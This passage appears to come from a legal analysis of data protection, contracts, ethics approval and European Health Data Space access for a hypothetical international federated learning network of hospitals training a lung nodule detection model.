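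The CJEU's *Case C‑683/21* (2023) concerned an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Lithuania's National Public Health Centre chose a company to build it in March 2020, and the centre's staff helped to write the app's questions. The two never signed a contract and the centre never acquired the app, but 3,802 people used it. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that the company was the sole controller, and the company argued that it was only a processor.

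In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (CJEU, 2023), the court held that a body in the centre's position can be a controller even if it did not process any data itself, unless it expressly objected before the app was released to the public. Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement between themselves, but they are joint controllers even without one. The operative part of the judgment also states that an authority can fine a controller for processing carried out by its processor, but only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. The controller cannot be fined for that processing if the processor pursued its own purposes or departed from the agreed framework.

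The nearest parallel to a network's coordinator is the advertising association in the CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024). IAB Europe wrote binding rules on how its members record and pass on internet users' consent choices. It had no direct access to the data, but the court held that such a body is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) notes that IAB Europe's power to suspend members who broke the rules also seemed to matter. IAB Europe's responsibility did not automatically extend to what third parties later did with the data.

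The hypothetical institute helps to write the protocol, chooses the model and can exclude a hospital. So it is probably a joint controller of the local training, even if secure aggregation hides every individual update from it. The SRB ruling might make the updates anonymous in the institute's hands, but that would not change its role, because it would still have helped to decide how the hospitals use their scans.

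The same distinction applies to federated analysis. In another EDPB example, a company commissions a market survey, gives detailed instructions and receives only statistics. It is still a controller, because it decided to have the survey done and chose what data to collect. A researcher who writes a query for the four hospitals and receives only counts is in much the same position. If the hospitals had published those counts on their own initiative, the researcher would have no role under the GDPR.

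### Disagreement among practitioners

People who build these networks disagree about the legal roles in them. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026), in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, interviewed 19 experts in law, medicine, data science and related fields between March 2024 and April 2025, all with practical experience of federated data sharing. One regarded the operator of the central infrastructure as a controller, while others thought it was a processor. The experts also struggled to classify the researchers who use the data, because they considered data in a secure environment anonymous to those researchers.

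Joint controllers need not carry equal responsibility. Their agreement can leave security and patients' requests to the hospital, while the researcher is responsible for the purpose and design of the query. One interviewee doubted that patients gain anything if a researcher must find a legal basis for data the researcher cannot see or secure, which is a reasonable objection to giving every participant identical duties.

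The study is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is, because the researchers looked for participants mainly in EU-funded projects and through personal recommendations. They also did not check the accounts against contracts or other documents. All the interviews predate the SRB and Russmedia judgments and the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on scientific research. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research* (2026) notes that the draft also covers how to divide responsibilities between controllers and processors, so a network should check its role table against the final text.

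### Roles in the example network

The table assigns roles in the invented network, on the assumption that the hospitals and the institute wrote the protocol together.

| Operation | Who decides why and how | Likely role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping scans for patient care | Each hospital | Hospital: sole controller |
| Selecting scans and training locally | Hospitals and institute, through the protocol | Joint controllers |
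| Combining the updates | Hospitals and institute | Joint controllers, if the updates are personal data |
| Hosting the server | Hospitals and institute; the cloud company settles technical details | Cloud company: processor |
| Packaging and supplying the shared model | Software company | None if the model is anonymous; otherwise controller |
| Running the model on a hospital's own computers | Treating hospital | Hospital: sole controller |
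| Running the model on the software company's server | Treating hospital | Hospital: controller; company: processor |

The last row changes if the software company keeps the scans to improve its product. It then has a purpose of its own, and under Article 28(10) a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing is considered a controller for that processing. The *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 supports the same conclusion. According to Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms*, the court found an online marketplace to be a joint controller with its advertisers because it pursued its own commercial aims and decided how, and for how long, listings appeared.

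The GDPR governs what the German institute does with the American and Indian hospitals' updates, if these are personal data, but it does not automatically govern how those hospitals use their own patients' records. Under HIPAA, American hospitals are "covered entities" with "business associates", while under Indian law a hospital is a "data fiduciary". Because these labels differ, the agreement should describe each member's tasks in plain words as well as giving its legal label.

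### Three contract models

The experts in Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani's study had seen projects use joint-controller arrangements, data processing agreements, or just a consortium agreement with a study protocol.

A joint-controller arrangement suits members who design the research together. It must specify who informs patients and who answers their requests, and the EDPB recommends that it also cover matters such as security, breaches and impact assessments. Patients can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers regardless of the arrangement, which does not bind authorities either. Peltonen and Chomutare call joint control with distributed responsibilities a fragile workaround that holds only until somebody tests it. Cautious lawyers may also extend joint control too far by making every partner jointly responsible for every operation. Listing the operations one by one,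 as in the table above, avoids this.

Joint controllers must make the essence of their arrangement available to patients. In April 2026, a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether they must publish it or may supply it on request (PPC Land, *German court asks CJEU must platforms publish GDPR joint controller details*, 2026). The case, C-287/26, is pending. A network can avoid the question by putting a one-page summary on each hospital's website.

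A data processing agreement suits the cloud company. Article 28(3) prescribes its main contents:

- The processor acts only on documented instructions and binds its staff to confidentiality.
- It secures the data and follows the rules on engaging subcontractors.
- It helps the controller with patients' requests, breaches and impact assessments.
- It deletes or returns the data at the end, as the controller chooses.
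- It gives the controller the information needed to prove compliance, and it allows audits.

The same agreement would fit the institute badly. A coordinator that chooses the model and shapes the protocol does more than follow instructions, and naming it a processor in a contract cannot change that. The institute would also have to obey four controllers. If the German hospital told it to keep all updates for later checks and the Finnish hospital told it to delete them, it would have no way to decide which instruction to follow.

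A consortium agreement with a protocol is the quickest option for a small, closed group. One interviewed expert described a consortium that had no separate governance model because its protocol already specified who could use the data and how. The expert expected this to change once new members joined and new studies began. The GDPR prescribes no legal form for a joint-controller arrangement, so a consortium agreement can serve as one, but only if it divides the duties. Many such agreements deal mainly with budgets and publications.

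The hypothetical network needs parts of all three. The hospitals and the institute could sign one framework agreement containing the joint-controller terms, attach a protocol for each study, and sign a processing agreement with the cloud company. A new study would then need a new protocol but no new contract. Fröhlich and colleagues, some of whom take part in the European health data project IDERHA, recommend a modular approach of this kind and report that several research projects have adopted the one IDERHA developed.

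### Why negotiations take so long

Promising that data will never leave the hospital helps open negotiations but often causes trouble later. Spain's data protection authority, in AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges*, says federated learning keeps information under the controller's control. One of Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani's interviewees described the approach as "a conversation about comfort", and the researchers conclude that it can bring reluctant hospitals into negotiations. But developers may later need to move some data temporarily or look at examples. In one project, the ethics approval stated that AI developers would not access the data, which became a problem when the network was built. It would be more accurate to promise that records stay in the hospital unless the agreement lists an exception.

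Another interviewee recalled that even a closed consortium struggled to get its agreement past lawyers in different countries. The lawyers had trouble with the central server, particularly with who could use it and what its host was responsible for, but little difficulty with the hospitals' own systems. A network could save time by negotiating the coordinator's duties first.

Peltonen and Chomutare give a similar account from inside one project, FederatedHealth, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia. The partners aimed to train language models on clinical notes in several languages to detect medical implants and adverse drug reactions. They spent months on a common model and a code of conduct, and firewall settings alone took weeks. Lawyers, clinicians and data scientists used "data quality" to mean different things. Peltonen and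 Chomutare say that most of the budget in such projects needs to go to coordination, governance and translation between disciplines.

Their article is a commentary by participants, not an evaluation. It gives no cost figures, and they judge the network a success because the institutions managed to work together. Still, the article and the interviews support the same main point, that the agreement takes longer than the engineering, so a budget that treats legal work as minor overhead is likely to be wrong.

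### Clauses the agreement needs

Besides the division of duties under data protection law, the framework agreement for the invented network should contain at least these terms:

- Permitted uses: the agreement names the purpose, the records each hospital will use, and prohibited acts such as trying to re-identify patients or training another product on the updates.
- Admission: a newcomer shows its ethics approval, legal basis and security measures, the existing members vote, and the newcomer signs a short accession form.
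- Security: every site meets a minimum standard and reports breaches within a fixed number of hours. The protocol fixes any masking and noise settings, because they affect whether an update is personal data.
- Audit: the institute logs each round, and members may inspect the log and, on notice, the server.
- Exit: the agreement sets a notice period and says whether a departing hospital may keep using the model. It also settles in advance what happens to that hospital's past contributions, which are hard to remove from a trained model.
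- Succession: another body takes over if the institute's funding ends. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani found that many projects have nobody designated for this and that organisations are reluctant to volunteer.

The members also need terms on compensation between themselves. Access decisions, ownership and the sharing of benefits usually take more argument.

### Who decides on access

Hospitals join a federated network partly to keep control of their records, but researchers want a single decision on access rather than a separate one from each hospital. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani call this a central paradox of such networks. Some of their interviewees insisted that each hospital must decide for itself. Others wanted a central data access committee, and one called individual permissions an "administrative nightmare".

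The experts suggested several compromises. Hospitals could agree to follow one member's decision, or a request could go ahead unless a hospital vetoed it. A central committee could advise while the hospitals decide, and one expert said that hospitals usually follow such advice. Another expert described fast, medium and slow tracks, with routine requests on the fast track and studies of children or rare conditions on the slow one. A hospital can't fully delegate its decisions if its own policy requires it to review every request.

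For the hypothetical network, it seems best to have two approval tracks, with each hospital keeping a veto in both. A central committee could approve retraining the nodule model on the same kinds of scans, and each hospital would have 15 working days to object. A new purpose, such as predicting survival, would need the consent of all four hospitals. The committee should examine the algorithm as well as the data request, since some models memorise more of their training data than others. Delegating approval to the committee would not relieve a hospital of its duties as a controller, which is a good reason to keep the veto.

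### Enforcing the agreement in software

*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) presents FLA³, a system that stops a server from accepting updates from a hospital whose ethics approval has expired. A contract alone would not stop the server. The team built FLA³ for BloodCounts!, an international consortium that studies blood tests, and installed it at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia.

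Each hospital's computer proves its identity with a digital certificate. Before every training round, the server then checks three conditions:

permission = study still valid AND hospital's membership still valid AND role allows the action

A "participant" may train and evaluate the model, while an "observer" may only evaluate it. The server refuses a request if any condition fails or information is missing. It logs each decision, and a digital signature reveals any later change to a signed entry.

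Suppose the invented Finnish hospital's ethics approval expires on 30 June. From 1 July the server would exclude the hospital's update and combine the other three. With the values from the earlier averaging example, the parameter would be about 0.59 instead of 0.55. The software would have enforced the agreement correctly but also changed the model, so the members should decide beforehand whether training continues or pauses when a member drops out.

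Zhang and colleagues tested the access rules on 47 cases, including attempts to get around them with missing or malformed information, and the system gave the expected answer every time. This shows that the software follows its rules, but people write those rules by hand and may misread an approval. The system also cannot detect when an authorised hospital sends a corrupt update. Live joint training at the five institutions was still waiting for approvals when the paper appeared. The researchers assessed the trained models' accuracy in a simulation with data from 25 English blood donation centres.

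### Ownership, benefits and unequal members

Peltonen and Chomutare consider it unresolved who holds the rights to a model that institutions in five countries have trained together. Copyright protects the program code, but it is uncertain whether it protects parameters that a computer has calculated. Data protection law does not settle ownership either, because the EDPB treats the role of controller as separate from intellectual property. A hospital can be a controller for the training without owning any rights to the model, so the contract has to create those rights.

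Joint ownership can block licensing, because in some countries one owner cannot license the model without the others' consent. In the invented network, it would be simpler for the institute to hold the rights and give each hospital a permanent free licence to use the model for its own patients. The institute could license the model to the software company only on terms the hospitals have approved. These terms should give the company the documents it needs as manufacturer.

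The members must also divide any income. If the software company paid €100,000 a year and the hospitals shared it by number of scans, the German hospital would receive €40,000 and the Indian hospital €10,000. If they split half the money equally and the other half by number of scans, the amounts would be €32,500 and €17,500. The number of scans is a poor measure of value because the Indian hospital contributes the fewest, but its patients and scanners may differ most from the others', and those differences help a model work elsewhere.

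The same problem affects voting. One of the experts Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani interviewed asked whether hospitals with larger data sets should have more say over access. If votes in the invented network were allocated by number of scans, the German hospital and either the Finnish or the American one could together decide everything. It would be better to give each hospital one vote and a veto over the use of its own records.

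Peltonen and Chomutare warn that federated learning may increase inequality, because taking part requires hardware and specialists that poorer institutions lack. They propose three tiers of membership. Full partners have the expertise, equipment and data to contribute to every part of the project. Contributing partners have some of these and take on selected tasks. Specialist partners supply one thing, such as a data set or a skill, and the full partners support them.

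Tiers are a realistic way to admit poorly equipped hospitals that could not meet identical requirements for all members. But a hospital that supplied only scans would be placed in the lowest tier, even if its scans were the ones most needed for the model. The agreement should therefore use tiers to divide work and costs, but not to allocate votes, licences or income.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health supports this. One of its six principles, inclusiveness and equity, calls for the widest possible fair access to AI for health, regardless of income. The principle has no legal force and offers no formula for dividing money or votes, but the Indian hospital can cite it in negotiations. The hospital might ask for a free licence, a test of the model on its own patients before release, and network funding for a graphics processor and a trained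 engineer. These could well be worth more to it than €17,500 a year.

Peltonen and Chomutare doubt that a global network is feasible for now. They expect successful networks to be regional, because neighbours already trust each other and have similar laws. BloodCounts! is partly a counterexample, since institutions in Europe, India and West Africa have installed the same system. But the missing approvals for live training support their caution. Of the four invented hospitals, the German and Finnish ones might do well to form the network first, with an admission clause written with the other two in mind. But the American and Indian hospitals should help draft the agreement from the start, or they will join on terms the Europeans have already settled.

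## Establishing the right to use patient records in each country

A hospital that trains a model on its own server is still using its patients' records, even if no personal data leaves the hospital. It needs a legal basis in its own country, and that basis does not cover hospitals in other countries. In the hypothetical nodule network, the German and Finnish hospitals can probably rely on research laws, and the American hospital on a waiver from a review board. The Indian hospital's position is the least certain because India is moving from an old set of rules to a new one.

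### The two tests in EU law

To use patient records under the GDPR, a hospital needs both a legal ground from Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and an exception to Article 9's ban on using health data. For research, the main Article 6 grounds are consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests. The usual Article 9 exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and an EU or national law that permits research on health data with safeguards.

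A public hospital can use the public-interest ground if EU or national law gives it a research task. A private body can also use this ground if the law covers its activities. Otherwise it may rely on legitimate interests, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November, set three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the use of personal data must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A private research institute would fail the second condition if it could train the nodule model just as well on a public collection of anonymous CT scans.

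Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for performing their own tasks, which rules it out for most public hospitals. This need not prevent a network from including both public and private members. In its consultation draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the EDPB accepts that joint controllers may rely on different legal bases. For the same training, the hypothetical German hospital could rely on public interest and the institute, if it is private, on legitimate interests.

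A hospital that wants to use its treatment records for research needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR that covers research, because the exception for providing care does not. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data, and the EDPB accepts that the hospital can often keep the same Article 6 ground. Clifford Chance's *How EDPB draft guidelines reshape scientific research under GDPR* (2026) notes that legitimate interests are never sufficient on their own for health data. The EDPB names a provision of the European Health Data Space as one possible Article 9 exception, but that regulation's rules on secondary use do not apply yet.

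### What the EDPB counts as research

The EDPB adopted its draft on scientific research on 15 April 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft matters because the GDPR gives scientific research several advantages, including the presumption of compatibility and longer storage, but does not define the term.

The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research. The work should follow a systematic method, meet the ethical standards of its field, produce results that others can check, and be independent. It should also aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and have the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. If it misses some, those running it must justify calling it research. Commercial work can qualify, so a drug company's clinical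 trial counts as research, but a retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases does not.

The hypothetical network should qualify if it trains the nodule model under a written protocol, lets qualified researchers choose the methods and publishes the results. If the software company later adjusted the model's alert threshold to suit customers and kept the results confidential, that work would fail the openness test and probably the general knowledge test too.

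The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) complained that the EDPB's draft lacks guidance on AI and machine learning. The complaint is largely fair. One of the draft's examples is a start-up studying bias in generative AI, but the project is academic in style and has a university partner. Hospitals would have learned more from an example in which a research model becomes a product.

### Consent and its limits

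Patients can consent to a defined area of scientific research, such as oncology, before anyone has planned the individual studies. The EDPB calls this broad consent. They cannot consent to "scientific research" in general. Under dynamic consent, researchers ask patients again for each new project or stage.

The EDPB gives a federated network of university hospitals as one of its examples of broad consent, and this is the closest official model for the invented network. Patients agree to research in a list of medical disciplines. The hospitals collect data under that consent for five years and then ask again, although researchers may keep using the earlier data for a set period. An ethics committee approves each project, and patients can follow new projects on a website or through a newsletter.

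A patient's consent to take part in a study is different from consent to the use of their data under the GDPR. Ethical rules or clinical trial law may require consent to take part even where the hospital relies on public interest, rather than consent, as its legal basis for using the data. One form can ask for both consents if it clearly separates the two requests.

This distinction matters for the reuse of trial data. Suppose the Finnish hospital has scans from an old lung cancer drug trial. If it used the trial data on the ground of public interest, it could probably use the same ground for the nodule model. If it relied on consent to that one trial, it would need new consent or another ground. According to apd.cat's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data*, the draft could allow researchers to use trial data to study other diseases, as long as the work remains scientific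 and keeps the safeguards.

Consent can also distort the data. For example, if 200 of the German hospital's 4,000 patients had lung cancer and many of them were too ill to reply, only 30% of them might agree, compared with 60% of the other patients. The hospital would then have 2,340 scans, 60 of them from cancer patients. The share of cancers would fall from 5% to 2.6%, and the missing cases would be the ones the model most needs. For old scans, a research law with good safeguards is usually a better choice than consent.

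### Safeguards, notice and objections

Article 89 makes the GDPR's advantages for research conditional on safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. The EDPB lists many other measures, including independent oversight, secure processing environments, contractual limits on further use and federated databases. Keeping scans in the hospital therefore helps to satisfy Article 89, but researchers still need a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Training on thousands of chest CTs will normally require a data protection impact assessment.

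The hospital must tell patients before using their treatment records for research. If it has their contact details, it should write to them. If it has no contact details and finding them would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB would accept a public notice, for instance on a website, in clinics and through patient organisations. A hospital that already expects to do research should not delete contact details. It must also update patients if the project later brings in partners outside the European Economic Area whom patients would not reasonably expect. The first notice should therefore mention the American and Indian hospitals, even if they join later.

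Patients can object to research based on public interest or legitimate interests for reasons relating to their own situation, such as a rare disease that makes them recognisable in coded data. The hospital may refuse only if it needs that patient's data for a task in the public interest. This is hard to argue for one scan out of 4,000, but more plausible in a study of 12 patients. The simplest course is to let patients opt out without giving a reason, which the EDPB lists as a possible safeguard. Removing a patient's influence from a model after training is much harder than excluding their data beforehand.

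### Why national law still differs

The GDPR lets each member state write its own research exceptions and add conditions for health data. IEU Monitoring (2025), summarising a study for the EDPS, reports that member states often interpret the rules differently and that some still require consent. The European Association of Urology told the EDPB that these differences, together with conflicting advice from ethics committees, will lead many studies to rely on consent by default.

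Germany's general research exception, in section 27 of its Federal Data Protection Act, applies only if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. The more specific Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals use their own treatment data for research in pseudonymised form, but generally forbids them to pass personal data to others under the same permission. Local training fits this law well, but sending out a model update that contains personal data could count as passing that data on. German hospitals therefore have a strong reason to use secure aggregation and test for leakage, or to find a second permission for sending updates. State hospital laws may add conditions.

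Finland's Data Protection Act has a public-interest ground for research and an exception for health data. The EDPB cites both provisions, along with section 31, which can limit patients' rights, but it notes that it has not reviewed the national laws it lists. The Finnish hospital can decide on the use of its own records, but research combining records from several Finnish organisations generally needs a permit from the national authority. The four hypothetical hospitals will therefore need a separate legal memo for each country, even for the two in the EU.

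### The United States

HIPAA lists permitted uses instead of setting a general test like Article 6. Four of these uses could apply to the American hospital if it has not de-identified its scans.

- **Authorisation:** the patient signs a form that describes the information, its recipients and the purpose. This is clear but slow for thousands of old scans.
- **Waiver:** an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee, or a privacy board allows research without authorisation. The risk to privacy must be minimal, and the researchers must show that they could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the identifiable records.
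- **Limited data set:** the hospital removes names, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may keep dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs a data use agreement and promises not to identify or contact patients.
- **Health-care operations:** the hospital may use records to assess and improve its own care without authorisation, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose.

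A waiver is probably the best route for joint training. A limited data set would also work if the training software needs scan dates but no direct identifiers. The health-care operations provision would cover checking how well the finished model performs on the hospital's own patients, but would be poorly suited to training with three foreign hospitals and publishing the results.

A hospital also normally needs authorisation from each patient before it accepts payment for identifiable health information. The research exception allows only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the information. If the hypothetical network shares the company's licence fees, the contract should make clear that the company is paying for the model and receives no patient records.

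### India and the United Kingdom

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has been law since August 2023, but most of it is not yet in force. The government published the accompanying rules in November 2025. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect at once, and those on registering consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties of hospitals and other data fiduciaries start in May 2027, 18 months after the rules were published. Officials have talked of shortening that period, so the Indian hospital should check the date before relying on it.

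Until then, private hospitals must still follow information technology rules from 2011, which treat medical records as sensitive. The rules require hospitals to get written consent to the purpose before collecting records, and to use the records only for that purpose. A consent form that mentions only treatment is therefore a weak basis for training a model.

The new Act relies mainly on consent, which must be specific and which patients can withdraw. It also lists some "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and epidemics, but has no general ground like the GDPR's legitimate interests. It does not treat health data as a special category. The most important provision for the network exempts research, archiving and statistics, if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work follows standards in the rules, including data minimisation and security.

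Training the nodule model could meet that condition because it involves no decisions about the patients in the training set, but reading a new patient's scan could not. The Act does not define research, so it is unclear how far the exemption covers a company's product development. Even if the exemption applied, the Indian hospital would still need ethics approval under national research guidelines.

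The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR. In its guidance *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), the British regulator, the ICO, says changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 make clear that commercial and privately funded work can be scientific research, and explain when consent can cover a broader area of research. A British hospital joining the network would also have to respect the separate duty of medical confidentiality. In England and Wales, researchers can apply for special approval to set that duty aside and use confidential records without consent.

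### When the purpose changes

A chest CT can serve several purposes. A radiologist uses it to treat the patient, and the hospital may use it to check how many nodules its radiologists miss. Adding it to the joint training set is research. If the software company wants to use it to test the next version of its product, the purpose may be commercial development.

These uses overlap, and a company can do genuine research. A change from research to product development is the most likely to invalidate an approval, because the presumption of compatibility covers only reuse for research. A hospital that wants to use research data for another purpose must carry out the full compatibility test and may also need a new exception for health data. American hospitals face a similar problem when an internal quality check becomes a study for publication, because permission to use records for health-care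 operations does not cover research.

Suppose the hypothetical network gets approval to "study AI detection of lung nodules" and finishes training in 2028. If the shared model is anonymous, the company can receive it without needing a legal ground under the GDPR. A year later, the company asks the hospitals for 500 of the original scans to test an update. The approval, patient notice and consent forms did not mention this. The hospitals should have described commercial supply and later testing from the start, and they should still require a new decision before the company receives any records.

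### Ethics review in four countries

An ethics committee judges whether research is acceptable. The network needs its approval as well as a legal ground under the GDPR, because neither replaces the other. The EU has a coordinated procedure for trials of medicines but none for studies of existing scans, so the network has to deal with each country separately.

German doctors normally consult an ethics committee before they do research with identifiable data. Finnish law generally requires no ethics opinion for a study that uses only existing records, though the hospital may ask for one. In the United States, a single institutional review board usually reviews the domestic part of federally funded research involving several institutions, but it has no authority over foreign hospitals. An Indian hospital needs approval from its own ethics committee, and may also need it from a health ministry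 committee that screens international collaborations.

Committees may also reach different conclusions about the same protocol. One might accept broad consent to lung research while another requires consent to the specific AI model. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, many national regulators and review bodies still interpret purpose and consent narrowly, which makes it harder to reuse data across borders.

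The network can save the most time by applying in every country at once. If approval took 10 weeks in Germany, 6 in Finland, 8 in the United States and 30 in India, applying to one country after another would take 54 weeks, while applying to all of them together would take 30. One core protocol with a short annex for each country would keep the applications consistent, and the hospitals could agree beforehand which changes need a new review everywhere. Committees within a country can accept each other's decisions, as American institutions do through reliance agreements. A committee can also read earlier opinions from other countries, though it will seldom be able to adopt them.

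The Indian application would determine the start date in this example, so the hospitals should begin with it. The other hospitals could also start training while the Indian application is pending, if the protocol allows a hospital to join late.

### The proposed ground for AI training

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with extra safeguards and an unconditional right to object. The Council kept the main idea in its October 2026 position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the Council's new Article 88 bis would allow the use of personal data for AI on this ground without consent. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, but the practice is disputed, and the new article would settle the dispute in their favour.

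The Commission proposed a new Article 9 exception for sensitive data. Developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would help a company that accidentally collects some people's diagnoses while gathering text from the internet, but it would be of little use to the nodule network, which collects health data on purpose.

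The package would also define scientific research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law currently defines it in its operative provisions, and that the definition could also influence copyright and research law. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, welcomes a definition and the Council's progress on it. The association, which represents research organisations and funders, wants the test to depend on a study's methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation. That would be better for hospitals, because a study that found the nodule model useless would still count as research.

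Supporters of the reform want simpler rules and more legal certainty. Some think the Council has already given up too much. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the Council's work on the package as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

Critics object to the AI provisions. The privacy group noyb accuses the member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans and creating "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). Its founder, Max Schrems, told The Irish Times that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (*Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). Stroebele Romero reports that NGOs call the provision a blanket permission.

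The critics are right that the new article would make it easier for developers to rely on legitimate interests, because legislators would already have endorsed AI development as an interest. But "blanket permission" is an overstatement if developers must still weigh their interests against people's rights, as that legal basis requires. The effect on hospitals would be small, because public hospitals usually cannot rely on legitimate interests and every hospital would still need an Article 9 exception for its scans. The software company might gain more, for example by training on records of how individual radiologists correct the model's findings, which are personal data about the radiologists.

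### Grounds for the example network

The table shows how these rules apply to joint training in the invented network, assuming that the German and Finnish hospitals are public, the Indian hospital is private, and all four hospitals use existing scans.

| Hospital | Ground | Approval | Patient notice | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Public interest, plus a German research law as the Article 9 exception | Ethics committee; separate check on whether the hospital may send updates | Before training: individual where possible, plus a public notice | Yes, for reasons specific to the patient; narrow grounds for refusal |
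| Finland | Public interest and the research exception in the Data Protection Act | Hospital's research permission; ethics opinion if the hospital asks for one | Before training: individual where possible, otherwise public | Yes, but national law can limit it |
| United States | HIPAA waiver, or a limited data set with a data use agreement | IRB or privacy board for the waiver | General privacy notice; no individual notice under a waiver | No general right; the hospital can usually refuse a requested restriction |
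| India | Written consent that covers research under the 2011 rules; from May 2027, consent or the research exemption | Ethics committee, and possibly the health ministry's screening committee | In the consent form; under the exemption, as the ethics committee requires | Patients can withdraw consent; no separate right under the exemption |

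## Applying for data through the European Health Data Space

The four hypothetical hospitals can train the nodule model on their own scans, but they may also want scans from hospitals outside the network. At present they would have to persuade each of those hospitals separately. Under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), once a health data access body approves an application for records held by a hospital in the EU, that hospital will have to supply them for secondary use. The rules are in Regulation (EU) 2025/327, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025). Nobody can apply until March 2029, when this part of the regulation takes effect.

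The same duty will bind the network's own European members. If a rival developer obtained a permit for chest CTs, the German hospital would have to provide them, even if the network had given its software company an exclusive licence to the shared model. But Article 1(8) does not affect contractual access to health data, so the EHDS adds a second route alongside the members' agreement.

### Finding data and stating a purpose

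An applicant starts by looking for datasets in a catalogue. Each hospital must describe its datasets to the access body and check the descriptions at least once a year. The access body publishes the descriptions in a national catalogue, and the European Commission will link the national catalogues in an EU catalogue. The entries give the source, scope and main characteristics of the data and the conditions of access, but contain no patient records.

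The Commission set the minimum contents of these entries on 18 September 2026. They must follow HealthDCAT-AP, a common format for describing health datasets, according to *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The *Guideline for data holders on data description* explains which data a hospital must describe and how. It was produced by TEHDAS2, an EU-funded joint project of national bodies preparing for the EHDS.

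It remains unclear what counts as one dataset. The German hospital might list "chest CT, 2018 to 2028", while the Finnish hospital lists its whole radiology archive. A search for chest CTs could then miss the Finnish scans. Drakvik, Franki and Peltola (2026) report in *Workshop on gaps and future needs for successful implementation* that Dutch speakers raised this problem at a meeting of about 130 participants in May 2026. Hospital records change daily, so they do not fit easily into a catalogue designed for fixed collections.

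The access body can approve only purposes on a closed list. Only public bodies can apply on the grounds of public health, policymaking or official statistics. The nodule network would apply on the grounds of scientific research, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, as well as developing products. The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high quality and safety in healthcare, medicines or devices. Companies can apply too, so if the hypothetical software company wanted 500 scans to test an update, it could seek its own permit instead of trying to extend the hospitals' research approval to cover the test.

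Users may not use the data for advertising, for decisions that harm individuals or groups, or to offer people worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit. They also may not use it to develop harmful products such as tobacco, or in ways that breach national ethics rules. The ban on harming groups partly addresses Jacquemin's concern about insurers. It would bind an insurer that obtained the data through the EHDS, but probably not one that only read the published results.

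### The permit, its deadlines and its cost

An applicant who needs only statistics, such as the number of chest CTs showing a nodule, can make a health data request. The access body has three months to assess it and then, where possible, another three to answer.

To train a model, the network needs a data permit. Its application must name the people who will use the scans, explain the purpose and expected benefit, describe the safeguards, and specify the computing tools. Data are anonymised by default, so the network would have to justify using pseudonymised scans. This should not be difficult, because practically every chest CT is unique. Raj (2026) emphasises in *Understanding the European Health Data Space* that the EHDS supplements the GDPR, so the network must also show a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR.

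The access body must grant the permit if the application meets the criteria and leaves no serious security risk. The deadlines run one after another:

| Step | Normal limit | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospital supplies the data to the access body | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body makes the data available to the user | 2 months | 2 months, unless it sets a longer period |
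| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

If the hypothetical institute applied on the first possible day in March 2029 and everyone kept to these limits, it could expect the scans between late November 2029 and late May 2030. An incomplete application would take longer. A hospital that misses its deadline risks a penalty for each day of delay, although member states decide how far administrative fines apply to public bodies.

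A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more. This is long enough to retrain a model several times, but changes to the permit require an amendment. Some workshop participants wanted more flexible permits because AI projects often change during development. The network could reduce the need for amendments by describing retraining and later testing in its first application.

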